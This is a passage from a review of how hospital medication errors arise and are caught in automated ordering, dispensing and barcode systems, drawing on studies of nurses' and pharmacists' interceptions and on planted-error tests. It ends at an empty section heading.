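# Clinicians catching and causing errors in automated medication systems

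## How a drug order is checked and how errors are counted

Many hospitals now manage their drugs through linked computer systems. A doctor enters an order on a computer, software checks it, a pharmacist reviews it, a technician or a machine supplies the drug, and a nurse scans a barcode at the bedside before giving it. This is usually called a closed-loop system because each step passes its data to the next without anyone copying it out. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) traces the American version back nearly fifty years. Pharmacists pressed for single-dose packaging in the 1970s, dispensing cabinets appeared in the 1980s, and order entry and barcode scanning followed in the 1990s. Adoption sped up after a 2009 federal law tied government payments to the use of electronic records.

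Machines now do the copying, matching and some of the arithmetic. People still work at every step, where they can catch someone else's error, make their own, or be led into one by the system. The National Academies' *Medication Errors*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007), estimated that a hospital patient is subject to about one medication error a day. Most of these errors do no harm or go unnoticed. The committee drew on research mostly from 1995 to 2005, before the machines were common.

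### From the screen to the bedside

One example is an order for heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting and that nurses often give through a drip. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, uses heparin to illustrate high-risk hospital drugs. The dose depends on the patient's weight, and staff have to keep testing the blood because too much heparin causes bleeding and too little lets clots form.

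The prescriber starts with computerized order entry (CPOE), also called electronic prescribing. She picks heparin from a list and fills in a structured form that offers the usual doses and frequencies. For common diagnoses, the hospital may have built a set of orders that she can enter together. Nobody has to decipher handwriting, but she still chooses the drug and which patient's record to open.

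Decision support is the part of the software that checks the order and shows warnings or advice. It compares the new drug with the patient's allergies and other drugs, looks for duplicates, and checks the dose against a permitted range, which the better systems adjust for age and kidney function. These checks need coded data, and ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), a safety guide from the US government's health-technology office, warns that an order typed as free text triggers no interaction check or other warning. The software also can't compensate for a wrong entry elsewhere in the record. If the chart gives 90 kg for a 60 kg patient, the software accepts a heparin dose suited to 90 kg. Some warnings, called hard stops, block the order, but most let the prescriber continue, which most prescribers do.

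The next step is order verification, a pharmacist's review before the drug is available for use. The pharmacist can ask whether the treatment makes sense for this patient and can call the prescriber to change it. In the US, this review is close to universal. The Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing*, guidance from a US hospital accreditor, exempts orders where waiting could hurt the patient, and cases where one practitioner orders, prepares and gives the drug. It does not allow hospitals to let software approve selected drugs as a blanket practice. Even so, automatic approval has spread. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification*, 51.6% of hospitals reported using it in 2016 and 73.4% in 2023. Those figures count any hospital that uses it for some orders, so they don't show how many orders skip the pharmacist. Shermock and colleagues report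 that in most of Finland, pharmacists review only limited groups of drugs, on weekdays and after the fact, and a nurse can give a dose that no pharmacist has reviewed.

The heparin may come from a technician in the pharmacy, from a robot that stores and picks packages by barcode, or from an automated dispensing cabinet, which is a locked, computer-controlled drug store on the ward. Scanning helps keep the wrong package from leaving the pharmacy or going into a drawer. When the pharmacy mixes an infusion, staff scan the ingredients, and many hospitals can also photograph them or confirm the amounts by weight. In American hospitals, the cabinet releases routine drugs only for a verified order. If a drug is needed urgently, a nurse can take it before verification, called a cabinet override, and staff match it to an order later. The nurse can still take the wrong vial from the cabinet. *Nexus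 of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists’ Activities, and the Emergency Department*, a 2024 review, lists wrong selection among the new errors that these machines have introduced.

In barcode administration, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug at the bedside, and the software compares both with the order. This covers what nurses learn as the five "rights": right patient, drug, dose, time and route. A match shows only that the dose agrees with the order. If the prescriber ordered three times too much heparin and the pharmacist missed the error, the scan will not flag it. At Helsinki University Hospital, nurses scan the outer box because single-dose packs are not yet available, so the scan confirms only the product, and the nurse is responsible for measuring the right amount.

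A smart infusion pump controls an intravenous drip. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* describes how the pump's software stores a library of drugs with set concentrations and dose limits, and gives an alert when someone programs the pump outside those limits. A wrong rate within the limits raises no alert. Some American hospitals connect pumps to the electronic record; without that link, nurses have to enter the settings by hand. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organization, rates barcode scanning as more reliable than a second person for confirming drug, dose and patient. It still supports having a person check pump settings and look for mixed-up lines.

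After the drug is given, someone has to read the blood tests and act on them. *Medication Administration Safety* (2008), a chapter in a US handbook for nurses, lists this monitoring as the fifth stage of the medication process, after ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administering. It notes that researchers have studied monitoring little.

### What counts as an error

A medication error is a preventable mistake in ordering, transcribing, dispensing, giving or monitoring a drug, whether or not it harms anyone. An adverse drug event (ADE) is an injury caused by the use of a drug, and it is preventable if an error led to it. According to AHRQ PSNet, about half of ADEs are preventable. A potential ADE is an error that could have injured the patient but did not, either by luck or because someone intercepted it. Interception means finding and correcting an error before it reaches the patient.

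Suppose the heparin order is for three times the proper dose. If the pharmacist corrects it, the order counts as a medication error and an intercepted potential ADE. If the patient receives the dose and by luck is not harmed, it is still a potential ADE. If the patient bleeds, it is a preventable ADE. A patient who bleeds on the correct dose, with proper monitoring, has had an ADE without any error. A vitamin tablet given an hour late is an error that would not be expected to harm anyone.

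Some researchers count every inappropriate use of a drug as an error, while others count only errors that could cause harm. In an example from the National Academies, the narrower count leaves out an order to take a drug by mouth when it exists only as an injection.

### Four roles

*Double-Checking* (David U, 2003) reprints a case involving two pharmacists. The first correctly calculated the volume of interferon for an infant as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 into the computer. The second repeated the calculation, got the same answer, and then misread the 0.68 on the screen as the 0.068 he expected.

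The first pharmacist made the error and the second passed it on, though he would have intercepted it if he had read the screen correctly. The design of the system can also lead a clinician into an error. U, who headed the Canadian sister organization of ISMP, separates slips that start in a person's own mind from those caused by the task or the display, such as a screen that shows decimal points badly. An error is system-related when the software's design or functions probably contributed to it and it would be unlikely on paper. This can be hard to judge. In the interferon case, the misplaced decimal point may have been a simple typing slip, or the screen may have made it easy to type and hard to spot, and it is unclear from the account which happened.

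### The arithmetic of checking

The detection rate of a check is the share of the errors present at that check that it finds. Whatever it misses goes on to the next one, which gives a simple formula:

*errors reaching patients = initial errors × (1 − first detection rate) × (1 − second detection rate) × … + errors added on the way and not caught*

The bulletin that U reprints defends double checks by calculating that if a pharmacy makes errors in 5% of the orders it dispenses, and a second person misses 5% of those errors, only 0.25% of orders go out with an error. The assumed detection rate of 95% is on the high side. ISMP also gives a figure of "up to 95%", but the rates in its own table of studies run from 9% to 100%, depending on the error and the kind of check.

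In an invented hospital with worse rates, prescribers enter 1,000 orders and get 60 wrong. The pharmacist finds 70% of the wrong orders, which is 42, and misses 18. The nurse finds half of those 18, and the other 9 reach patients (60 × 0.3 × 0.5). Nurses also make 20 errors while preparing and giving the drugs. No later check exists to catch these, so all 20 reach patients, bringing the total to 29.

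Nurses caused more errors than they caught (20 against 9), but their check halved the number of prescribing errors that reached patients, from 18 to 9. Removing that check would not prevent the nurses' own 20 errors, since someone still has to give the drugs. Prescribers made three times as many errors as nurses but accounted for less than a third of those that reached patients, because their orders went through two later checks while the nurses' work went through none.

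The table changes one thing at a time.

| | Wrong orders | Pharmacist catches | Nurse catches | Wrong orders reaching patients | All errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 42 | 9 | 9 | 29 |
| No nurse check | 60 | 42 | 0 | 18 | 38 |
| Twice as many wrong orders | 120 | 84 | 18 | 18 | 38 |
| Pharmacist finds only 40% | 60 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 38 |

Patients are equally worse off in each of the last three rows, but a manager who looked only at the log of catches would get a different impression. The log shows 51 catches at the starting point and 102 when prescribers make twice as many errors, which the manager might mistake for greater vigilance. When the pharmacist gets worse, the total falls from 51 to 42 while the nurses' catches double, though the nurses have done nothing differently. Calculating a detection rate also requires the number of missed errors,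 which the log does not contain.

The formula leaves out harm, so it treats a late vitamin and a heparin overdose alike. *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines*, a 2021 British economic model of injectable drugs, follows the same chain but adds a final branch for whether an undetected error hurts the patient. Few data were available for that branch because researchers tend to report potential rather than actual harm. The model also shows that a check can fail because the second nurse misses the error or never does the check.

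### When checkers trust one another

Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if the nurse finds half of the errors that the pharmacist missed. If the 50% comes from a test on other errors, multiplying is valid only if the two checks are independent, meaning that the nurse is just as likely to catch an error when the pharmacist has missed it. The checks are often not independent. A badly displayed decimal point can fool both the pharmacist and the nurse, and the errors left after the first check are likely to be harder to see.

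Trust has a similar effect. A nurse who sees that a pharmacist has approved an order has a reason to look at it less closely, even though the wrong orders that most need a close look also carry that approval. ISMP lists excessive trust in a colleague among the common causes of failed double checks, along with deference to authority, habit, and the belief that someone else will catch any mistake. A prescriber who counts on the pharmacist to catch mistakes may also take less care, which would raise the initial figure of 60.

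Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants have a standard correction for dependence between errors. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas. A person who would miss a share *k* of errors when working independently misses (1 + *k*)/2 of them under "high" dependence on an earlier failure. With *k* at 50%, the nurse misses 75% of what the pharmacist let through, and 13.5 wrong orders reach patients instead of 9. Under "low" dependence, the nurse misses (1 + 19*k*)/20, and about 9.5 wrong orders reach patients. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the weights in the formulas were assumed in a 1983 handbook with no documented basis.

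Yang and Park's first estimates of the weight, from students running a simulated reactor, ranged from about 20% to 100%, compared with 50% for the handbook's "high" level.

Independent checks are rare on hospital wards, even where policy requires a second person. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital through 5,140 doses. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, only 36 (1%) got an independent one. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. When a double check was required, errors were about as common whether or not nurses completed it (odds ratio 0.89, with a range of 0.65 to 1.21 that includes no effect). Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked a dose by choice (odds ratio 0.71), though nurses who choose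 to check may also be more careful in other ways.

In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), 29 errors could still have been caught at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses reviewed the incorrect step together and did not notice the error.

### Finding the errors to count

In a real hospital, nobody would know the figure of 60. A pharmacist's log would contain the 42 catches. An observer at the bedside who compares each dose with the order would find the nurses' 20 errors but could miss the 9 wrong orders, because the nurses gave those doses as ordered. The National Academies describe a comparison of three ways of finding ADEs in the same hospital population. Together, the three methods found 617 events. Chart review found 65% of them, computer surveillance 45% and voluntary reports 4%. Only 12% of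 the events turned up in both chart review and computer surveillance.

Studies also differ in whether they report errors per order, dose, admission or day in hospital. Even among studies that reported errors per admission, published rates of prescribing error ranged from 12.3 to 1,400 per 1,000 admissions. The highest rate came from the study with the most thorough search, in which a trained reviewer read the charts and orders and the researchers prompted nurses and pharmacists to report errors they had seen.

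## Who stops errors: cohort studies and pharmacists' logs

In 1993, when doctors still wrote most hospital orders by hand, researchers in Boston made an unusually thorough six-month search for drug errors on 11 wards, five of them intensive care units, in two large teaching hospitals. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) describes how nurse investigators visited every ward at least once a day, asked the staff about errors and read each patient's record. When they found a possible error, someone from the same profession interviewed the people involved and promised not to use their answers to discipline them. A group that included doctors, nurses and pharmacists then decided where in the process things had gone wrong.

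The researchers counted only errors that had injured a patient or could have done so, which excluded most late doses of vitamins, for example. They found 70 preventable adverse drug events (ADEs) and 194 potential ADEs, and traced these 264 events to 334 errors. They estimated that the patients had received about 700,000 doses, so there were about 5 serious errors per 10,000 doses. The rate per patient was higher. In a companion paper, Bates and colleagues reported that 6.5% of patients had an ADE, whether or not an error caused it, and that another 5.5% had a potential one.

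| Stage | Errors | Share of all errors | Caught before reaching the patient | Led to an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 39% | 63 (48%) | 41 |
| Transcription | 40 | 12% | 13 (33%) | 2 |
| Dispensing | 38 | 11% | 13 (34%) | 4 |
| Administration | 126 | 38% | 2 (2%) | 40 |
| All stages | 334 | 100% | 91 (27%) | 87 |

Nurses made 86% of the interceptions and pharmacists 12%. Of the 63 wrong orders that someone caught, nurses caught 55 and pharmacists 8.

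### Why nurses caught so many errors and colleagues caught so few of theirs

As in the invented hospital of the previous section, there was usually nobody after the bedside nurse to catch a mistake. Staff caught 35 of the 50 wrong doses that arose in ordering (70%) but only 2 of the 34 that arose in administration (6%). This gap doesn't mean that nurses were less careful with their own work than with other people's. Later incident reports have the same pattern. In *Medication-related incidents at 19 hospitals*, most reported prescribing errors never reached the patient, while most administration errors did, usually without harm.

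Nurses also had more chances to catch a wrong order than pharmacists did. A nurse checked the medication sheet after a secretary copied the doctor's handwritten order onto it, and a nurse gave the drug after the pharmacy supplied it. Pharmacists sometimes lacked the test results that would have shown an order was wrong. At one of the two hospitals, the pharmacy knew about an allergy only if someone had noted it on the order.

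Skill still played some part in catching errors. Nurses stopped 10 orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, though they gave such drugs to five other patients. But the split between nurses and pharmacists reflects a paper system. Electronic ordering removes the copying step and the nurse's check of the copy, and in American hospitals it sends nearly every order to a pharmacist who can open the patient's chart.

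The error counts also depend on an unusual coding rule, under which failing to catch an error counted as making one. If a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy supplied it and a nurse gave it, the researchers counted three errors, because each person could have prevented it. Applying this rule throughout the invented hospital would raise the nurses' errors from 20 to 29 and attribute 18 to the pharmacists, who started none of them.

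In Boston, 55 of the 264 events involved errors at more than one stage, which is why there were 70 more errors than events. Ordering comes first, so any event with an ordering error must have begun there. Ordering therefore started about 49% of the events, although it accounted for only 39% of the errors. At least 71 of the 126 administration errors did not follow an earlier error, while some of the other 55 may have been failures to catch someone else's mistake.

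Leape and colleagues can't have applied the rule to every wrong order, because staff failed to catch 67 ordering errors, and two missed checks for each would have added 134 errors instead of the 70 they counted. They probably counted a missed check as an error only when the staff member could reasonably have spotted the problem, so the line between missing an error and causing one is partly a matter of judgment.

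Of the 67 ordering errors that nobody caught, 41 (61%) led to an injury, compared with 40 of the 124 uncaught administration errors (32%). Wrong orders may be more dangerous because staff can repeat them dose after dose. The investigators may also have missed many harmless wrong orders that nobody questioned, which would inflate the 61%.

The researchers probably missed interceptions too. If a nurse heard a wrong dose over the telephone and the doctor corrected it before she wrote it down, there was no record to find. Leape and colleagues thought the true interception rate might be considerably higher for this reason. They also acknowledged that they must have missed some errors, which would have the opposite effect on the rate.

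### What pharmacists write down

Using pharmacists' logs takes fewer resources than employing a team of investigators. Pharmacists record the orders they had to correct, and researchers classify the entries afterwards. *The Epidemiology of Prescribing Errors* (Bobb, Gleason and colleagues, 2004) used this method for one week in 2002 at a 700-bed hospital in Chicago, where prescribers still wrote orders by hand. Pharmacists reviewed almost every order before releasing the drug, using a computer that checked for allergies and interactions and showed current laboratory results. They logged errors in 1,111 of 17,808 orders (6.2%). Nearly two-thirds of the errors occurred at admission, often because staff had a poor history of what the patient took at home.

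The reviewers judged that 342 of these errors would at least have required extra monitoring if they had reached the patient. Pharmacists in the Boston study intercepted only about 11 errors in six months. The Chicago log covered a whole hospital instead of 11 wards, and the pharmacists there had better information, but how the data were collected probably explains much of the gap. Chicago's pharmacists recorded their own catches as they made them, while nurse investigators in Boston gathered reports on the wards.

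The Chicago hospital was preparing to install computerized order entry. The researchers rated 64.4% of the errors as likely to be prevented by the system, 22.4% as possibly prevented, depending on its features, and 13.2% as unlikely to be prevented. Most of the errors in the likely group would have done no harm, such as an order that nobody could carry out without asking the prescriber what it meant. Among the 342 more serious errors, the researchers rated 30% as likely to be prevented, including 43% of those that could have caused actual harm but only 20% of those in dose.

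These forecasts came from people who were helping to design the hospital's system, and they didn't subtract any errors that the software might add. Bobb and colleagues did foresee one such error. On a paper order, a doctor who didn't know the dose of a patient's usual medicine could write just the name, which prompted a nurse or pharmacist to find out the rest. If software refuses incomplete orders, the doctor might put off ordering the medicine and then forget it.

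In 2019, pharmacists were still finding many errors in electronic orders. Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues (2021) had pharmacists at 11 American hospitals with electronic records log the prescribing errors they intercepted during order verification. Each hospital kept its log for six weeks, some only on selected wards. The pharmacists intercepted 7,187 errors, with a median of 39 per 1,000 patient days. About a third were errors of dose, rate or frequency, and a fifth were duplicate treatments. In one case, a prescriber meant to change a patient's insulin from 18 units to 16 but ordered 16 units per kilogram, which came to 984 units.

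Local reviewers rated 2.4% of the errors as potentially life-threatening and 46.6% as potentially serious. The serious category is broad because, on the standard scale the researchers adapted, it starts with errors that would have required monitoring to rule out harm. Ratings also varied greatly between hospitals. Reviewers rated 79% of errors as potentially serious at one hospital and 4% at another.

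Catching a potentially serious error also doesn't necessarily prevent an injury. To estimate savings, Cabri and colleagues assumed that 2.6% of the serious and life-threatening catches had each averted an adverse drug event, or about 92 injuries from 3,524 catches. They deliberately chose a cautious figure, half of a published estimate of 5.2%, but even the full estimate would mean that most catches prevented no injury.

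The hospital rates ranged from 4 to 87 errors per 1,000 patient days. A hospital with a low rate might have careful prescribers, good order templates, or pharmacists who miss many errors. It might also let pharmacists adjust doses and times on their own authority, without logging the changes. Pharmacists may also tire of filling in forms. The median rate of serious and life-threatening catches was 30 per 1,000 patient days at hospitals that had not kept such records before, compared with 16 at hospitals where the practice was established. Cabri and colleagues suggest that reporting fatigue partly explains the difference. They had no count of the errors that pharmacists missed.

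*Pharmacists' Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards in a Malaysian Public Hospital* reports that pharmacists intervened on 3.3% of 357,760 electronic prescriptions in a year. That is about half the Chicago rate per order, but the Chicago log included many handwritten orders that were only missing details, most of which software can require.

### Catches away from the order screen

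The 11 hospitals' log covered only order verification. It left out advice that pharmacists gave on ward rounds before anyone entered an order, and problems they noticed later while monitoring patients. In some settings, these would account for most of the errors pharmacists catch.

For *A prospective, multicenter study of pharmacist activities resulting in medication error interception* (2012), Patanwala, Sanders and colleagues asked pharmacists in four American emergency departments to record every error they intercepted over a combined 1,000 hours. The pharmacists recorded 364 interceptions. They made 51.4% of these while consulting with other staff and 34.9% while reviewing written or computerized orders. A third of the interceptions concerned spoken orders, which a pharmacist at a screen elsewhere in the building would not have heard. Emergency departments rely on spoken orders more than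 most wards do, so these proportions may differ in other settings.

*Drug Errors and Related Interventions Reported by United States Clinical Pharmacists*, by Kuo, Touchette and Marinac, covers 779 complete reports collected in 2010 from pharmacists who worked directly with patients in hospitals and outpatient clinics. The pharmacists found 70% of the errors by reading patients' records and only 3% through the pharmacy's computer alerts. They learned of 11% from other staff and 8% from patients. These pharmacists did little dispensing, so they may have seen fewer alerts than colleagues in a central pharmacy. Only 42% of the errors they reported were stopped before reaching a patient, and one of the others ended in a death.

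The best evidence on errors caught by nurses comes from intensive care, and it shows that written records miss many of these catches. *Recovery from medical errors* covers 147 days of data, including 150 hours in which observers watched the nurses directly. The researchers found 142 medical errors of all kinds that nurses had recovered, meaning that they either stopped the error or limited the damage. Observers saw 86 of these during the 150 hours, about one every hour and three-quarters. The researchers' other methods found only 56 over the 147 days. Nurses stopped 69% of the errors before they reached the patient, and only those count as interceptions in this report.

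Logbooks produce much lower numbers. Ann Rogers and colleagues asked 502 critical care nurses to keep a logbook for 28 days, according to a US government agency's summary, *Registered nurses are key to detecting, correcting, and preventing medical errors during critical care*. The nurses recorded 367 errors, an average of one per nurse every 38 days, and 318 nurses recorded none. By contrast, *Nurses' role in medical error recovery* (Gaffney, Hatcher and Milligan, 2016) reviews studies in which nurses recovered as many as one error per shift.

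Working conditions can't plausibly account for a range that wide. A nurse who asks a doctor to fix a dose may consider it ordinary conversation and never record it. Reports from memory, in contrast, overrepresent dramatic cases. Dykes, Rothschild and Hurley (2010), in *Medical errors recovered by critical care nurses*, surveyed volunteer nurses online about errors they had recovered in the previous year. Based on the nurses' answers, nearly a quarter of those errors were potentially lethal.

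Nurses' own errors are just as hard to count. In a 2025 review, *Understanding Medication Errors in Intensive Care Settings and Operating Rooms*, published error rates in intensive care range from 1.32% to 31.7%. *A Complex Intervention to Minimize Medication Error by Nurses in Intensive Care* (2025) attributes some of the uncertainty to nurses being afraid to report their errors. No one can tell from such figures whether intensive care nurses catch more errors than they make.

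Focus groups give a better idea of how clinicians catch errors. In *Strategies used by critical care nurses to identify, interrupt, and correct medical errors*, nurses described eight ways of noticing an error, including knowing the patient, the plan of care, and the colleagues involved, all knowledge that a barcode scanner lacks. The nurses also listed six ways of getting an error corrected, one of which was to persevere. They may need to, because some Boston nurses and pharmacists had trouble finding out which doctor had written a doubtful order, and others were rebuffed when they questioned an order.

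### Errors that pharmacists traced to the software

Some logs include a box for errors that the ordering software contributed to. Loustalot, Berdot and colleagues (2019) used one in *The impact of interventions by pharmacists collected in a computerised physician order entry context*, their study of the Georges-Pompidou European Hospital in Paris, which had installed electronic ordering in 2000. Over 13 months in 2015 and 2016, pharmacists there recorded 2,141 usable interventions and marked 14.7% as system-related. In a study at the same hospital about ten years earlier, the share was 49%.

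Three-quarters of the system-related errors were wrong doses, mostly because the prescriber had picked the wrong unit. A doctor who wanted 10 mg of bisoprolol, a heart drug, could order ten 5 mg tablets by mistake. Other errors came from choosing the wrong line in a drop-down menu, or from an order that expired without anyone renewing it. The reviewers found the system-related errors about as dangerous as the rest.

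The fall from 49% to 14.7% probably reflects some learning. The hospital trained each new group of junior doctors on the software, and pharmacists helped them with orders during rounds. But both figures are shares of what pharmacists chose to log, and the share can fall when other kinds of entry increase. The pharmacists also didn't record everything. Loustalot and colleagues give the example of an order for 1 mg of an antibiotic that comes in 400 mg tablets, where the prescriber obviously meant one tablet. A pharmacist might add a comment to such an order without logging an intervention, so a typical software error would go uncounted.

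National figures from France are lower still. *Characteristics of Pharmacist's interventions triggered by prescribing errors related to computerized physician order entry* (Videau, Charpiat and colleagues, 2021) covers 331,678 interventions that pharmacists at 319 hospitals entered in a shared database from 2014 to 2018. The pharmacists marked 8.2% as system-related. One of these involved an order for 150 ampoules of a painkiller a day instead of 150 mg.

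How often pharmacists mark an intervention as system-related seems to depend on who they are. Senior pharmacists marked 9.2% of their interventions this way and pharmacy residents 5.4%, while 87 of the hospitals marked none in five years. It is hard to believe that the software at more than a quarter of the hospitals never contributed to an error. Videau and colleagues also cite a review of 14 studies in which the software-related share of prescribing errors ranged from 6.1% to 77.7%.

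Videau and colleagues found a lower share with software that the French health authority had certified (5.5%) than with other software (9.4%), and concluded that certified systems lead to fewer errors. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't include the number of orders for each group, and hospitals that buy certified software may differ in how their pharmacists use the form. The figures are a reason to test the products against each other, as Videau and colleagues also recommend.

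### Whether doctors take the advice, and whether they should

A pharmacist who spots an error stops it only if someone changes the order. At the Paris hospital, doctors accepted 23% of pharmacists' advice in the earlier study and 74.1% in the later one. In the earlier period, pharmacists reviewed orders in the pharmacy and did not join ward rounds. By 2015, they were joining rounds and giving most of their advice by phone or in person.

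Doctors accepted 85% of pharmacists' spoken advice and 49% of their on-screen comments. The difference remained large after Loustalot and colleagues adjusted for the type of ward and the kind of problem. Pharmacists chose which method to use, and they were more likely to phone about something urgent. The software also gave doctors no way to answer a comment, so a doctor could reject one for good reason without leaving an explanation. Acceptance was lower on surgical wards (64%) than on medical wards (79%), perhaps because surgeons spend much of the day in the operating room.

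Some of the rise in the acceptance rate since the first study may come from record-keeping. Pharmacists sometimes left out of their logs advice that doctors always refused, such as warnings about certain drug interactions, which raises the rate even if doctors accept no more advice than before. But the researchers also counted advice as not accepted if the patient went home before the doctor could act on it, which lowers the rate.

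Acceptance rates elsewhere depend just as much on definitions. The Malaysian hospital reported 95.5%. Kuo and colleagues reported about 89%, but in 28% of all cases the pharmacist could legally make the change herself. Doctors accepted roughly 85% of the advice in the remaining cases. Cabri and colleagues logged only the interventions that doctors accepted, so their data do not include refusals.

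French doctors accepted 78.9% of pharmacists' interventions on system-related errors and 67.6% of those on other errors. Videau and colleagues suggest that doctors more often consider software errors serious, but the Paris reviewers found no such difference in severity. A simpler explanation is that an order for 150 ampoules is clearly a mistake, while a doctor may have reasons for choosing a drug that a guideline advises against.

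For the same reason, a refusal doesn't show that an error got through. The pharmacist may have been wrong or lacked a fact the doctor knew. Acceptance doesn't prove the advice right either. A busy doctor may agree to a change because it seems harmless, and if the change was a mistake, the log records the pharmacist's error as a catch. Researchers seldom go back to find out. The Paris researchers did not investigate the reasons for refusals in general, but they could explain the most alarming ones. Reviewers had rated 42 of the questioned orders as potentially life-threatening, and doctors declined to change six of them. In all six cases, the record listed an allergy the patient did not have.

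## Checks tested against a known number of errors

Pharmacists' logs leave out the errors that pharmacists missed. To measure how many errors staff miss, researchers can either have an observer recheck every dose after the staff have finished with it, or plant errors and count how many the staff find.

*Incidence, type and causes of dispensing errors* (James, Barlow and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 60 studies from hospital and community pharmacies. Of the British studies, 88% relied on forms that staff filled in after an error, while two-thirds of the American ones used observers. Only two of the 60 studies planted errors. When researchers used both observers and forms on the same 3,337 prescriptions at one mail-order pharmacy, the observers found 16 errors and the forms recorded none.

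### Doses that a pharmacist had already checked

Jennifer Cina and colleagues published the best-known count of this kind in 2006. For seven months, observers at an academic hospital examined doses that technicians had filled and a pharmacist had checked against the order. The counts are in *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*, a summary from AHRQ, the US agency that helped pay for the study.

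| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doses filled by technicians | 140,755 | |
| Wrong doses | 5,075 | 3.6% of all doses |
| Caught by the pharmacist | 4,016 | 79% of wrong doses |
| Missed by the pharmacist | 1,059 | 21% of wrong doses, or 0.75% of all doses |
| Missed errors that could have injured a patient | 249 | 23.5% of missed errors |
| Of these, serious | 70 | 28% of the 249 |
| Of these, life-threatening | 2 | 0.8% of the 249 |

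The formula from the first section gives the same answer. Multiplying the 3.6% of doses that were wrong by the 21% of those that the pharmacist missed gives about 0.75%, or one undetected error in every 133 doses, and one potentially harmful undetected error in every 565. *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events*, a follow-up by Poon, Cina and colleagues at what appears to be the same hospital, puts the pharmacy's output at 5.9 million doses a year. If the same rates held on nights and weekends, about 120 wrong doses would have left the pharmacy each day, 29 of them potentially harmful. Nurses would have stopped some of these, as staff in the Boston study of 1993 stopped about a third of dispensing errors.

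Most of the missed errors were minor, partly because this research group counted any departure from the order or pharmacy policy as an error, including the wrong number of tablets. The potentially harmful ones mainly involved the wrong drug (36%), the wrong strength (35%) or the wrong form (21%), such as a slow-release tablet in place of an ordinary one.

Pharmacists may have done better with the most dangerous mistakes. A panel of doctors rated 26 of the technicians' errors as potentially life-threatening, including an adult-strength drug bound for newborns in intensive care. Only two of these appear among the missed errors, which implies that pharmacists caught the other 24 (92%). With so few cases, the difference from 79% could be due to chance.

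The true detection rate may have been a little below 79%, because errors that both the pharmacist and the observer missed were not counted. If observers overlooked one in ten of the errors that pharmacists missed, the true rate was about 77%.

### Fictitious patients and staged mistakes

Cina's pharmacists checked whether a dose matched its order. *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* (Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues, 2013) tested whether pharmacy staff notice when the order itself is wrong. A panel of hospital pharmacists wrote medication records for three invented patients and put 40 errors into them: wrong doses, duplicate drugs, interactions, and drugs that the patient's condition ruled out. Staff at 57 pharmacies screened the records as if the patients were real and reported what they found.

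Clinicians detected 59% of the errors and correctly handled 57% of all errors. They dealt properly with nearly every error they noticed, so most of the failures were errors they had not noticed.

The 59% reflects the combined performance of pharmacists, technicians and their software. Only one pharmacy had no computer system for screening orders, so the study can't show how much the software contributed. It does suggest that human effort made a difference. Pharmacies where someone checked children's doses by hand, with or without software, had about twice the odds of handling an error correctly as pharmacies that did not check them at all. Qualified technicians and written protocols were each associated with odds about 30% higher. But better-run pharmacies may be more likely to have all of these things, which could also explain the higher odds.

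Pharmacists may well be better at matching than at judging, but comparing 59% with 79% doesn't establish this. The two studies took place in different countries with different staff, and an expert panel chose the Dutch errors, while the American ones arose by accident.

In smaller simulations, detection varied with the type of error. In *A room of errors simulation to improve pharmacy operators’ knowledge*, 14 pharmacists and technicians who prepare cancer drugs looked for planted mistakes in a staged preparation and found 70% of them on average. Thirteen participants noticed a vial of the wrong drug, but only eight noticed that the infusion bag held glucose instead of salt solution. Few participants reported lapses in technique, such as touching a syringe plunger. Nurses in a simulated chemotherapy clinic, using two different checklists, found between none and 90% of each type of error.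 Specific instructions helped them more than general reminders.

*Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) reports a similar exercise in which doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants prepared and gave an opioid. Only 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, and the same share noticed an allergy in the record. 60% saw that the name on the wristband did not match the record. The median score was higher, at 6 out of 8, because half of the items were tasks to perform rather than errors to notice. For example, 95% drew up the right volume.

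### Being watched and being tested

People may work more carefully when they know a researcher is watching (the Hawthorne effect). In a study like Cina's, this would make both technicians and pharmacists look better than they usually are. When a study compares a ward before and after new equipment arrives, the effect matters only if it is stronger in one period, for instance because staff are keen to show that the equipment works.

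Some researchers conceal what they are looking for. For *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* (2021), Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues told nurses at a Rotterdam hospital that observers were studying the medication process, without mentioning errors. This probably reduces the effect of observation on nurses' behavior, though a nurse may still take extra care when a stranger is watching.

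When researchers plant errors, they know exactly how many there are, including any that an observer would have missed. But planted errors are usually much more frequent than real ones. The Dutch records contained an average of 4.5 errors each time a pharmacy screened a patient. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a 2025 trial in which pharmacists compared pictures of pills, 24 of every 100 fills were wrong, nearly seven times the rate among Cina's technicians (one wrong dose in 28). People have more reason to check carefully when they expect errors more often.

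James and colleagues also warn that planted errors may not represent the range of real errors. The Dutch panel chose errors that were relevant and clear-cut, which should have made them easier to spot than many real ones. On the other hand, pharmacists can't phone the ward about a fictional patient, which may make some errors harder to catch. On balance, the 59% is more likely to be too high than too low, because the staff knew the records were a test.

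### Scanning in the pharmacy

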